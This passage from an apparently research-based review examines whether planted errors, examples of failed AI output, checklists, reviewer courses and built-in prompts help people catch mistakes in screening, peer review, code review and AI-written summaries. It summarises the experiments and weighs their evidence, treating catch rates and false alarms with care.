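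McCarley, Kramer and colleagues, in *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, had people look for knives in X-ray images of cluttered bags over five sessions. Sensitivity rose, and eye tracking showed that this came entirely from recognising knives better once people looked at them. The students in the experiment by Becker and colleagues improved instead by looking in better places, probably because they were searching for a T, which everyone already recognises, whereas a knife seen end-on under a hairdryer takes some learning. Planted items may therefore teach people what an error looks like or remind them to look for it, depending on the task.

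What people learned about knives did not transfer well. Innovations Report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates* says that the 16 volunteers lost their advantage when the researchers changed the sizes of the knives. Kramer said, "There wasn't a lot of transfer." The baggage experiment with bursts of frequent targets was a little more encouraging, because the bursts helped even though their guns and knives differed from those in the rest of the task. Training can evidently carry over to new examples of a familiar category, at least sometimes, but there is much less evidence that it carries over to a new category.

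### Learning what is harmless

One response to narrow transfer is to teach people what harmless items look like instead of relying on examples of threats. A homemade bomb can look like almost anything, but most bags contain the same phones, shoes and chargers, so someone who knows those items well might notice whatever doesn't belong. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* (Muhl-Richardson, Parker and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea on 60 people with no screening experience.

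Everyone sorted 196 X-ray images of single objects into categories and learned after each one whether they were right. One group saw only threats, another saw only harmless items, and a third saw equal numbers of both. All three then judged 168 bags, half of which contained a threat that nobody had seen in training. The first four columns of figures come from the study, and the last applies the d_a formula from the previous section to the group averages.

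| Items in training | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | d_a (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats only | 74% | 38% | 1.00 | −0.18 | 1.01 |
| Harmless items only | 62% | 15% | 1.46 | 0.42 | 1.04 |
| Both | 70% | 19% | 1.45 | 0.19 | 1.22 |

People who had studied only threats flagged 38% of the harmless bags. Those who had studied only harmless items flagged far fewer harmless bags but missed more threats. Both groups that studied harmless items had a clearly higher d′ than the group that studied only threats.

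However, the groups differ a lot in response bias, and d′ can mislead in such cases. With s set to 0.5, as Sterchi and colleagues suggest for X-ray inspection, the advantage of studying only harmless items almost disappears. A value of 0.5 may be too low for novices, so the true figures could lie anywhere between the two columns. Studying both kinds of item gives better results than studying only threats on either measure, and Muhl-Richardson and colleagues expect trainers to adopt this approach.

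Some harmless items appeared in both the training and the test, while the threats were always new, so the researchers also looked separately at bags in which at most one item came from the training on harmless items. The group that had studied harmless items still had a higher d′ than the group that had studied threats (1.34 against 0.81), so repetition does not explain the difference.

The method showed less benefit when compared with ordinary practice. In the last experiment, 32 novices trained over two days. Half sorted harmless items, one at a time and then three at a time, and practised on some full bags with feedback. The other half spent the same amount of time practising on full bags with feedback. In loosely packed bags, the first group caught 81% of threats and the second 74%, with similar false-alarm rates, but the difference in d′ was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).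 Neither kind of training helped much when objects overlapped heavily, as they often do in real luggage. In those bags, the groups caught only 44% and 41% of threats.

### Evidence from real checkpoints

There is little public evidence that projection helps screeners catch real threats. Becker and colleagues mention research by Catchpole and colleagues, who found that detection rose at airports that had adopted the system compared with airports that had not. Screeners there also said it made the job more engaging. But airports that adopt a new system may also be better managed. Becker and colleagues give no figures, and they note that the performance data are classified, so outsiders can't check how well projection works or whether airports have chosen sensible settings for it.

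Covert tests don't show whether projection works either. In 2015 the US Department of Homeland Security tested its own checkpoints, and staff failed to stop 95% of the dangerous items, according to Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help*. That result is hard to compare with the 88% catch rate for projected threats at the European airport in the study of realism, because the two numbers come from different countries and the covert test may have involved more than X-ray images. To measure the effect of projection, someone would have to run the same covert test at checkpoints with and without it.

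In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted cases to a breast-screening task did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen every image. Planted cases could still help a single reader, but an organisation that can afford a second reviewer may not need planted errors.

### Planting errors in AI-generated work

The office assistant who checks AI-written market summaries is in a similar position to a screener. Most of what they check is fine, and nobody tells them about the errors they miss. Their firm could copy the airports by planting errors in some of the summaries and revealing each one as soon as the assistant finishes checking it. The firm would have to keep the correct versions so that a planted error the assistant missed did not reach a client.

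The firm should plant every kind of error it cares about. If it planted only invented citations, the assistant would probably get better at checking citations but no better at noticing a missing subsidy. Copies of mistakes the AI system has made are safer than made-up ones. The results on harmless items suggest that practice material should also include plenty of correct summaries. Airports can reuse images of knives from year to year, but AI systems change often, so a library of last year's mistakes may prepare reviewers for errors that the current system no longer makes.

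Checking planted errors also takes working time. In the experiments by Becker and colleagues where catch rates rose by 6 to 8 percentage points, a quarter of the screens were plants. Suppose the assistant has 1,000 claims to check, 50 of which are wrong. Planting at that rate would add about 330 claims, or roughly four hours of work at 46 seconds each, and the assistant would catch three or four more real errors. That is over an hour per error, and the estimate assumes that results from letter searches apply to market summaries. A lower rate would take less time but would presumably do less to change what people expect. It might still be worthwhile to measure the assistant's catch rate, which the firm could not otherwise know.

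It is also uncertain how strong the low-prevalence effect is in this kind of work. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which the effect appeared only when people received feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, rarity had the opposite effect, and people began to count more borderline cases as targets. Reviewers of AI output mostly work without feedback, so they may not become as reluctant to flag errors as people in the original experiments. But unlike screeners, who have to look at every bag, reviewers can stop checking once they grow used to correct answers. None of the baggage experiments tested whether planted errors prevent that, although knowing that some errors are certainly there might give people a reason to keep looking.

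The biggest difference is that a screener who looks at the right part of the image and knows what a gun looks like can see the threat. Most of the errors in the market summary only show up after a calculation, a search or a look through the folder. Planted errors could remind the assistant to do these checks, much as the probes directed people's eyes towards likely shapes. They would do little to help the assistant spot the flawed inference about household demand, because that takes knowledge of the trade.

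## Does seeing examples of failed AI output help?

Showing people examples of failed AI output once, before they start, would be easier than continually planting errors in their everyday work. The examples could reduce undeserved trust in the AI system, so that people check more, or they could teach people what errors look like. Researchers have studied these two effects separately. In experiments on trust, people use automated aids that sometimes give wrong advice. In most experiments on recognition, people try to tell AI-generated faces or texts from human ones, which is a different task from finding errors.

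### Seeing an automated aid fail

Much of the evidence on trust comes from a group at the Berlin Institute of Technology, which has people supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When a valve leaks or a sensor breaks, an automated aid names the fault and suggests a repair. People can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but they have to click on each reading to see it, so the researchers know which ones they checked.

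Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used this simulation in 2008 with 24 people. Some saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during training, while others only heard that it could. Those who had seen it fail later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though not always completely. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of all participants followed the aid when it made a wrong diagnosis in the test. Those five people are too few to show whether the training improved decisions as well as checking.

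The evidence is clearer in a larger experiment, *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010). The researchers first taught 88 engineering students to diagnose faults by hand, then told them always to cross-check the aid. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end. Of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail, nine (20%) followed this wrong diagnosis, compared with two (4.5%) of the 44 who had.

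Almost all of that difference came from students who had seen only five correct diagnoses. Among them, six of the 22 who had not seen an early failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with none of the 22 who had. Among students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses, three without an early failure and two with one followed the wrong diagnosis. The effect of the early failure may have worn off within two hours, but with so few errors this could easily be chance.

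Checking more readings also solved only part of the problem. Students who had seen a failure looked at 97% of the readings they needed, while the others looked at 92%. But five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading that contradicted it. Four of those five apparently clicked through the readings without taking them in.

These students could also diagnose faults themselves, so they were not non-experts. Seeing the aid fail only had to prompt them to use that skill. The office assistant who has seen an AI summary go wrong may become warier of the claim about household demand but still be unable to judge it.

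The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic and concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid uncritically. Experts show this bias too. The Berlin results are consistent with this conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", because two students followed the wrong diagnosis even though they had seen the aid fail earlier that day.

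### Which failures people have seen

The aid can also fail by not raising an alarm when something breaks. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether people who have experienced missed alarms also become more careful about wrong diagnoses. The researchers told all 23 students in the analysis that the aid could fail, and about half also experienced two missed alarms during training.

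The first time the aid missed a fault in the test, 80% of the students who had only heard about failures missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. The second time, the rates were 22% and 18%. The students who had only heard about failures had apparently learned much the same lesson from one real miss. This is less reassuring for AI-generated work, because a broken valve soon pushes the readings out of range, but an invented citation may never be noticed.

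Experiencing missed alarms did not help students catch wrong diagnoses. When the aid named the wrong fault at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, in almost equal numbers from both groups. Similarly, the researchers' earlier work found that people who had seen wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more carefully but didn't watch more closely for missed alarms.

This resembles the letter-search experiments, in which planted Ts helped people find Ts but not Os. A trainer who wants people to check for omissions therefore has to show them examples of omissions.

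Overreliance also varies widely between experiments. The 74% is far above the 20% in the later study, although nobody in either group had seen a wrong diagnosis. The students in the later study may have done better because they had to pass a test of manual diagnosis before taking part.

### Do people reject more correct answers?

The Berlin experiments focus on wrong diagnoses that people accepted rather than correct ones they rejected, so they cannot fully distinguish better error detection from greater suspicion.

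Extra checking needn't cause false alarms, though. A student who reads the gauges and understands them will confirm a correct diagnosis. A wary person who can't interpret the evidence can rely only on suspicion, and may reject good answers along with bad ones. Non-expert reviewers are in that position whenever a check requires knowledge of the field.

A single failure can also lower trust for some time. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, trust fell sharply after one wrong diagnosis. It recovered slowly while the aid worked correctly, but stayed below that of students who had not seen the failure. If people react as strongly to chatbots, a course that opens with a spectacular mistake could discourage them from using a tool that is usually right.

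It is hard to find experiments that show people a chatbot's errors before a task and then count both the wrong answers they accept and the correct ones they reject. Without both counts, it is unclear whether seeing the errors helps people tell wrong answers from correct ones or only makes them more suspicious of every answer.

### Learning to recognise AI-made faces

Research on detecting AI-made faces and text gives better evidence on whether people can learn a pattern from labelled examples. It can also show how they learn it, and whether what they learn lasts as the technology changes. It provides little evidence about finding mistakes, because a summary can be right or wrong whether a person or an AI wrote it.

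In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (PNAS, June 2026), Dawel, George and colleagues had 45 people rate about 100 faces for symmetry, proportion, attractiveness, distinctiveness, memorability and expressiveness. Participants learned which faces were AI-generated, but had to work out from the examples how the six qualities differed between AI and human faces.

The tests before and after training used faces that did not appear in the training. In one test, people had to pick the AI face out of one AI face and two human faces, so guessing would give 33%. Dawel, Mah and colleagues report in *People can learn to spot AI faces* that average accuracy on this test rose from 40% to 80%. Every participant improved, and several came close to 100%. People who took the test twice without training did not show the same gains, so practice at the test doesn't explain them. A laboratory in Canada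 obtained equally strong results, and the training worked just as well online.

People had to choose exactly one face each time, so becoming more suspicious could not have produced this improvement. Under the usual assumptions, 40% on such a test corresponds to a d′ of about 0.2, and 80% to about 1.65. The intelligence analysts who attended a presentation on typical flaws improved by only 0.36 in d′. This comparison is rough because the images and tests were different.

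Dawel and colleagues deliberately avoided visual flaws, and they call earlier training on such flaws largely ineffective. That seems a little harsh, given the analysts' gain and *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025), in which a simple training procedure raised people's performance above chance. But flaws such as a misshapen ear can disappear with a software update or a different prompt, as Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* explains. A fraudster can also choose a picture without any flaws.

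The six qualities arise because a generator composes a new face from patterns that many faces in its training data share, which pulls the result towards the average. AI faces are on the whole more symmetrical, well-proportioned and attractive than human faces, but less expressive and distinctive. Dawel, in UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), describes them as almost "too good to be true". People can judge these qualities accurately but often draw the wrong conclusion, assuming that an odd-looking face must be artificial.

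It is less clear that attention to these qualities caused the improvement. The control study compared training with no training and had no group that saw the same labelled faces without rating them, so seeing the 100 labelled faces might have been enough on its own. Research on text suggests that labels alone can teach people a fair amount.

### Learning to recognise AI-written text

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked people to judge whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or from GPT-3, which was then a leading language model. Without training, people were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. The researchers then tried three short kinds of training on 1,170 other people:

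- Written instructions told people to look for repetition and factual problems and not to rely on grammar or style.
- Labelled examples had people judge three practice texts and then gave them the answer with an explanation.
- Paired examples did the same with a human text and a machine text side by side.

The table shows how often people correctly flagged machine-written text (the catch rate) and how often they wrongly flagged human-written text (the false-alarm rate). The catch rates are averages over the three types of text. The other figures are calculated from the share of texts that people called human, assuming that half the texts were machine-written.

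| Training | Accuracy | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36% | 35% | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Written instructions | 52% | 39% | 35% | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Labelled examples | 55% | 50% | 39% | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Paired examples | 53% | 50% | 45% | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Both kinds of examples raised the catch rate to about 50%. With paired examples, most of the increase came from greater suspicion, much as with Trainee A in the worked example. Labelled examples did better, and only they improved overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount. That improvement was small, and it was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately.

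Labelled examples also changed what people paid attention to. In a sample of untrained people's explanations, 25% of the reasons were about the text's content and 47% were about its form, such as spelling or tone. After training with examples, 50% were about content and roughly a third were about form. This may be the most useful result for anyone who trains reviewers, because factual errors are in the content. But Clark and colleagues warn that better reasons did not necessarily lead to correct judgments.

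Three examples are very few. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, gave 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short texts, each with one by a person and one by GPT-4o. About half the participants learned after each pair whether they had correctly told the two apart, while the others got their results only at the end. Nobody explained which features to look for.

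Participants who got immediate feedback chose correctly 65% of the time, compared with 55% for the others. These are averages over the whole session, so they understate what people could do by the end. The fitted trend for the feedback group rises from slightly above 50% at the start to about 75% at the end, although the results for individual trials vary widely. There was no later test of whether the skill lasted.

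Feedback seems mainly to have corrected wrong beliefs. People found the AI text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, but tended to assume that the more readable text was human. Feedback weakened that assumption and made people's confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Without feedback, people who were completely sure were right less than half the time, whereas with feedback they were right more often when they felt sure.

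Participants who used AI more often did no better in either group. Employers may therefore be wrong to expect staff to learn a system's weaknesses simply by using it, because people rarely find out during ordinary use that they have misjudged something.

### Do the examples go out of date?

A pattern that people know from one AI system can disappear in the next, as the results of Clark and colleagues show. Untrained people could tell GPT-2's texts from human ones 58% of the time, but for its successor, GPT-3, they could do so only 50% of the time. For stories, accuracy fell from 62% to 48%. Many people still looked for bad grammar, which GPT-3 had largely stopped producing.

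Outdated beliefs can be worse than none. In the Czech experiment, several people without feedback were consistently wrong and did worse than chance, probably because they stuck to a flawed rule.

Something similar could happen with errors. Suppose the assistant learns from examples that AI systems invent reports, and so checks that every cited report exists. A newer system might cite real reports but misstate what they contain. The assistant would then find each report, feel reassured and pass on the mistake. None of the studies of faces and text trained people on one system's output and tested them on its successor's, so any estimate of how quickly learned patterns lose their value is an inference.

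### Does checking a good system teach people to trust it?

Rowe argues in the blog post *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less* that students who check AI answers usually find no mistakes, because mistakes become rarer and harder to catch as models improve. The students learn that the system is reliable and that checking is a waste of effort, although their teachers hoped checking would make them sceptical. Rowe compares this to extinction, in which a habit fades when it stops bringing a reward.

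Rowe offers no data, but the Berlin experiments tested part of the argument. Students' trust in the aid rose while it kept working, but their checking did not fall significantly, even over 20 faults and two hours. Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to follow a wrong one than students who had seen five (11% against 14%). In the experiment with missed alarms, students checked only about 60% of the relevant readings, and that share did not fall significantly over nine correct diagnoses.

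This counts against the idea that people quickly stop checking, but a two-hour laboratory session may not show how they would behave over a year in an office. The students also knew that researchers were recording their behaviour, and they had been told to cross-check. Some people in the survey by Kelley and colleagues had stopped checking, for much the same reason that Rowe gives.

Some of the extra trust may also be justified. A person who checks many answers competently and finds them correct has learned something true about the system. The trouble is that a weak checker sees the same clean record as a good one. Suppose the assistant checks 40 claims and finds no errors. The highest error rate p that is compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, solves this equation:

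(1 − p × catch rate)⁴⁰ = 0.05

p is about 7% if the assistant catches every error and about 14%, or five to six wrong claims in every 40, if the assistant catches only half. The assistant probably doesn't know which is true, and may well conclude that the system rarely makes mistakes.

Rowe proposes teaching people which claims they can check independently, and having them practise on tasks where checking brings a visible result. Planted errors would provide such results even when the system makes very few mistakes.

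### Do general strategies last longer?

Examples of flaws become outdated, so the usual response is to teach something more general than a list of them. Dawel and colleagues argue that their approach may last longer because it targets tendencies inherent in generative AI. This is plausible, but they have not yet shown it. All their AI faces came from one generator, StyleGAN3, which dates from 2021. They acknowledge that the clues may shift with other models and that they do not know whether the benefits last.

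Memorability, one of the six qualities, already looks doubtful as a general clue. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, people remembered AI faces better than human ones, although AI faces are supposed to be less memorable. Both findings can be true, since a face that seems forgettable may still be easy to recognise later. But a clue could also point in opposite directions for different generators, and someone trained on the wrong generator would be misled.

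General strategies for finding errors are more likely to stay useful when the AI model changes. Adding up the regional sales exposes a wrong total whichever system wrote the summary, and reading the cited report exposes a false claim about it. These checks compare the output with something outside the AI system, so they don't depend on which errors that system tends to make. No experiment described here has tested this by following reviewers from one model to the next.

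Advice can also be too general to be useful. In the research on warnings, a general notice did not help, but descriptions of a system's typical failures did. Specific advice may therefore help most now but go out of date first. A course could teach checks that stay useful and add current examples to show where they are most needed, but someone would have to replace the examples whenever the system changes.

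Labelled training examples are much harder to produce for errors than for AI-generated faces or text. Researchers who generate faces already know which ones are artificial, but an expert has to find each new mistake.

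## Do checklists and short reviewer courses help?

Checklists and short courses tell reviewers in general terms what to look for, so these methods need fewer fresh examples of mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from scientific peer review and software development, where people have long checked each other's work. Most people in these studies knew the field, unlike the office assistant.

### The BMJ trial

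The main trial of reviewer training took place at the BMJ, a general medical journal. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues randomly assigned 607 of the journal's reviewers to a full-day workshop, a self-taught package sent by post, or no training. Both kinds of training covered what editors want from a review and how to judge a randomised trial.

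The researchers took three published papers about ways of organising medical care, removed the authors' names, and planted nine major and five minor errors in each. Reviewers received the first paper before any training, the second two to three months after it, and the third about six months after it.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reviewers missed most of the major errors. They found on average 2.58 of the nine in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Haste is an unlikely explanation, since both trained and untrained reviewers spent just under two hours on a paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 meta-analysis.

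Training helped a little at first. On the second paper, the two trained groups found 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, compared with 2.13 in the untrained group. The posted package worked about as well as a day in a classroom. On the third paper, Schroter and colleagues found no evidence of a benefit.

The benefit may have shrunk rather than vanished. *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, reports that trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 errors and untrained reviewers 2.7, in a single trial of 418 people. These figures probably come from the third BMJ paper, because *Keep calm and carry on* gives 418 as the smallest number of reviewers for any of the three. The table assumes that they do.

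| Paper | All reviewers | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, before training | 2.58 | Similar | Similar |
| Second, after 2–3 months | 2.71 | 3.14 and 2.96 | 2.13 |
| Third, after about 6 months | 3.0 | 3.25 | 2.7 |

On that reading, the trained reviewers' lead fell from about 0.9 errors to 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.20 to 0.90. Schroter and colleagues may have missed this remaining lead because they compared each trained group separately with the untrained one, which makes a small difference harder to detect. But nearly a third of the original 607 reviewers did not review the third paper, and those who stayed may have been keener.

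Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection (92% and 84%, against 76%). Every test paper had nine major errors, so rejection was presumably the right answer. But the trial included no sound papers, so it can't show whether the training also made reviewers harsher on good work. Vague suspicion alone would not have raised the error count, because reviewers had to name a specific planted error. Reviewers who list more complaints will name more of the planted errors, though, and the trial's main outcomes did not include the number of incorrect complaints.

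Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed that its randomisation was biased, compared with under 40% of the others. Those who rejected the paper may have done so because they found the error, or they may have decided to reject it first and then looked for reasons.

Adding a second reader might help more than a course. On the second paper, an untrained reviewer caught 24% of the major errors and a trained one about 34%. Two untrained reviewers would together catch 42% if their misses were unrelated, but the real figure would be lower because reviewers tend to find the same errors. A second reader also takes time on every document, whereas the firm pays for a course once.

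It is hard to say how non-experts would have done on the same course. They have more to learn about randomisation than BMJ reviewers do, so they might gain more. But Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about a study's context, and a short course on judging trials would not give newcomers the background to catch those.

### Other reviewer training

Cochrane's review covers ten randomised trials, and rates how far the evidence for each result can be trusted.

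| What reviewers received | Outcome | Effect | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emailed reminders to use reporting checklists | Completeness of papers | Little or none | Moderate |
| Training | Errors found, out of nine | 0.55 more | Low |
| Training | Rated quality of reviews | Little or none | Low |
| Individual feedback on scoring | Agreement between grant reviewers | Little or none | Low |
| Video course | Agreement between grant reviewers | Little or none | Very low |

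The result on errors comes from a single trial, apparently the BMJ's, so the review does not independently confirm that trial's finding. The other nine trials may be better evidence of whether reviewers' reports read well than of whether reviewers catch mistakes.

The best-supported result concerns checklist reminders. A reporting checklist lists what a paper should report, such as how patients were allocated to treatments, so these emails asked reviewers to look for omissions. In two trials with 421 manuscripts, the reminders raised the share of adequately reported items by only 2 percentage points, and the true effect could have been zero. This was a severe test, however, because for a reminder to improve a paper, the reviewer had to open the checklist, spot the gap and mention it, and then the authors had to fill it. Reviewers could have caught omissions that the authors didn't fix.

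Longer training might work better. *Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course on review quality* (Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 doctoral students in health research, who are closer to non-experts than the BMJ's reviewers. The students had 12 hours of lectures and 12 hours of workshops over about 18 weeks. In the workshops, they reviewed manuscripts that the BMJ was considering. Two BMJ editors scored the reviews that each student wrote alone before and after the course, without knowing which were which.

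The average score rose by 0.36 on a five-point scale, which Rohmann and colleagues call an improvement that matters to editors. In the older trial, however, the self-taught group scored 0.29 higher than the untrained group on the same instrument, and Schroter and colleagues thought that difference too small to matter. The new study had no control group and used no papers with planted errors, so it cannot show whether the students caught more mistakes. It also failed to show that they had become as good as the journal's actual reviewers.

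The students' ratings of how well they knew what to look for rose much more, from 2.8 to 4.2 out of 5. The two scales measure different things, but a trainer who relied on the students' ratings would probably overestimate how much the course had helped.

### Checklists in code review

Many software teams have a second developer read a change to a program before it goes into use. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 developers to review 160 lines of code that contained two security flaws. The code wrote users' email addresses and unencrypted passwords to a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

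The researchers randomly divided the developers into four groups. One group simply reviewed the code, and another was told to focus on security. The last two groups were also told to focus on security and were given a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 items, and the other's had seven, chosen to suit this code. Both checklists covered both flaws.

| Instructions | Found the logged passwords | Found MD5 |
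|---|---|---|
| None about security | 3% | 21% |
| Focus on security | 46% | 61% |
| Focus on security, 22-item checklist | 46% | 57% |
| Focus on security, 7-item checklist | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints the last figure as 61%, but 28 of 41 developers is 68%.)

Braz and colleagues found that a single instruction raised developers' average chance of finding either of two flaws from 12% to 54%, or a little over fourfold. They say the instruction made developers eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure refers to odds.

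The researchers detected no benefit from the checklists, but with about 40 people in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate one. For MD5, the results are compatible with the short checklist lowering the catch rate by as much as 13 percentage points or raising it by as much as 28.

The gain here was far larger than in the BMJ trial, but that doesn't show that an instruction works better than a course, because the BMJ reviewers already knew they were supposed to find methodological errors. Many of the developers without the instruction looked at other things, such as the structure of the code, so the instruction made the task clear. The office assistant may be in a similar position if a manager only says "have a quick look at this". Asking the assistant to check the total and the sources would take almost no effort and might help a good deal.

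The instruction may also have increased false alarms, which the experiment did not measure. All the developers saw the same faulty code, and Braz and colleagues do not report how often people complained about code that was fine. When Sterchi and colleagues told airport screeners to be stricter, both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate rose.

Students are closer to non-expert reviewers than working developers are, but the results of studies on students are mixed. Braz and colleagues cite a study by Oladele and Adedayo in which students with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms as students who read the code in their own way. Together, these two results are better evidence that students learned to tell good code from bad than a higher catch rate alone would be. But another study of students, by Akinola and Osofisan, found no significant difference, and neither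 did two studies of people checking software requirements. The effect may depend on what is in the checklist and what its readers already know.

### When a checklist can work

The developers' explanations help explain why the checklists did so little. Of the 76 developers who had one, 32 thought it was helpful. Some had read past the logged passwords, but went back after seeing the relevant item on the checklist and could then see the problem.

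MD5 was different because most of the developers with a checklist who missed it and explained why said they lacked the knowledge. One had considered MD5 during the review and judged it a good choice. A checklist can draw such a reviewer's attention to the right line, but they will still think the line is fine.

A checklist should therefore work when somebody can list the error in advance and the reader can recognise it once they look in the right place. The four mistakes in the invented market summary meet these conditions to different degrees:

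- **The wrong total.** "Do the regional figures add up?" is enough, because the assistant can do the sum.
- **The invented report.** "Can you open every cited source?" also works, although it takes longer.
- **The missing subsidy deadline.** "Is anything important missing?" leaves the assistant with the original problem. "Does the summary say when each subsidy closes?" would catch the omission, but somebody has to know beforehand that subsidy deadlines matter.
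- **The inference about household demand.** "Does the evidence support the conclusion?" would probably get a yes, because the shipments did rise by 20%.

An expert can put the knowledge a reviewer lacks into the checklist. The item "shipments to wholesalers are not sales to households" would let the assistant catch that inference without knowing the trade. Checking "the code must not use MD5" takes less knowledge than answering "is the encryption strong enough?". Some of the developers who found MD5 complained that their checklist was not specific enough.

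Specific checklist items cover only the mistakes the expert foresaw. A firm that adds an item after every mistake will end up with a very long checklist, and Braz and colleagues cite a warning that people are less likely to read through a long one. A few developers in their study opened the checklist only after finishing the review, or ignored it altogether. Checklist items also go out of date as AI systems change, much as training examples do.

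### Prompts built into the review

Software can prompt people while they work, so they don't have to rely on remembering what a course taught them. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) describes a test of such prompts by the consulting firm Accenture and researchers from MIT. In the test, 140 of the firm's research staff wrote two executive summaries from ChatGPT output. One group saw highlighting on passages that were correct, possibly wrong or possibly incomplete. A second group saw highlighting only on the possibly wrong or incomplete passages, and a third saw none.

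Full highlighting helped people find more errors and omissions, but they took longer. Chakraborty, Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the middle version gave the best balance. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, the experimenters' article in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports better accuracy without significantly more time, which may describe that middle version. Chakraborty gives no error rates, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

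Highlighting also does part of the reviewer's job by showing them where to look. How much it can help depends on how well the tool chooses passages. If the tool often missed errors, reviewers might still learn to skip unmarked passages.

Another kind of prompt, called a cognitive forcing function, makes people think without pointing to the error. People have to complete it before they can continue. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two such prompts on 214 people, who each reviewed five AI-written plans and the drafts based on them. Three of the plans each had a planted error, such as a missing step, that carried over into the draft.

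The assumptions prompt asked participants to pick a step in the plan and say what the AI system had assumed. The what-if prompt asked them to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. Participants saw one prompt, both, or neither.

People who saw the assumptions prompt accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who saw the what-if prompt accepted the most. These two groups differed by a statistically significant amount, but neither differed significantly from the group without a prompt. The main results therefore don't fully support the paper's conclusion that the assumptions prompt reduced overreliance.

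An analysis in the paper's appendix, which adjusts for the task and for people's characteristics, conflicts with the raw results. In the raw results, accuracy was highest with the assumptions prompt, followed by both prompts, no prompt, and the what-if prompt. The adjusted analysis reverses this order, with 33% accuracy for the assumptions prompt and 52% for no prompt. It also implies that people did better on the faulty plans, although the raw results show that they did worse.

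Ghosh and colleagues may have accidentally modelled wrong answers instead of right ones. If so, the adjusted accuracy would be 67% with the assumptions prompt and 48% without a prompt, which would support their conclusion. But the appendix gives two p-values for this comparison, 0.002 and, after a correction for multiple comparisons, 0.33, so it remains unclear whether the prompt is better than none.

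The prompts showed no sign of making people more suspicious of good work. The group without a prompt rejected correct drafts most often, though the differences were not significant. In separate interviews with 12 people, the prompts often led participants to return to the source material, including some who had hardly looked at it before. Rechecking the source could help the assistant with the missing subsidy.

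People's opinions of the prompts were again a poor guide to which ones worked. Participants found the combination of both prompts the most helpful, but it did not significantly reduce overreliance. Ghosh and colleagues also describe earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues, in which the prompts that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating. A firm that chose its prompts by surveying staff could easily pick an ineffective one.

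### Does the benefit last without the prompt?

Neither experiment on prompts went on to test people without the prompts. Ghosh and colleagues' participants saw the same kind of prompt in all five tasks, and the whole session lasted about an hour. Braz and colleagues did not test whether developers who had been told to focus on security would do so in their next review.

The Accenture experiment offers some indirect evidence. Afterwards, participants rated whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for in AI output, and their ratings did not differ between the groups. Chakraborty interprets this as a sign that people still overestimated their ability to find errors. A simpler interpretation is that the highlighting helped people while it was on the screen but did not teach them anything they noticed. People can learn without noticing, so only a test without highlighting could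 show whether they had learned to find errors.

Some kinds of help may have longer-lasting effects. Ghosh and colleagues mention research on explanations of why an AI system chose one option over a plausible alternative, some of which supported longer-term learning. Such explanations give people information about the subject, whereas a prompt to consider assumptions is mainly an instruction to think.

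A firm that controls the software can leave the prompt switched on. Lasting skill matters more when the assistant checks a summary that arrives by email, where no prompt appears. But a permanent prompt may lose its effect. In the Berlin experiments, some students clicked through every relevant reading and still followed the wrong diagnosis. An assistant who has answered the same question every day for a year may start to answer it without thinking.

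A firm could test both possibilities fairly easily. It could have its staff work with a prompt for several months, then turn the prompt off for a randomly chosen half and compare how many planted errors and how many correct claims each half flagged.

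## Does teaching people to evaluate AI answers critically help?

Lessons in critical evaluation are meant to apply to anything a chatbot produces, whereas a checklist only suits the documents it was written for. Controlled studies suggest that such lessons can change how people use a chatbot, but have not clearly shown that people get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In one experiment, the main effect was that pupils rejected more correct answers. There is better evidence for lateral reading, a way of checking sources that researchers have mostly tested on websites.

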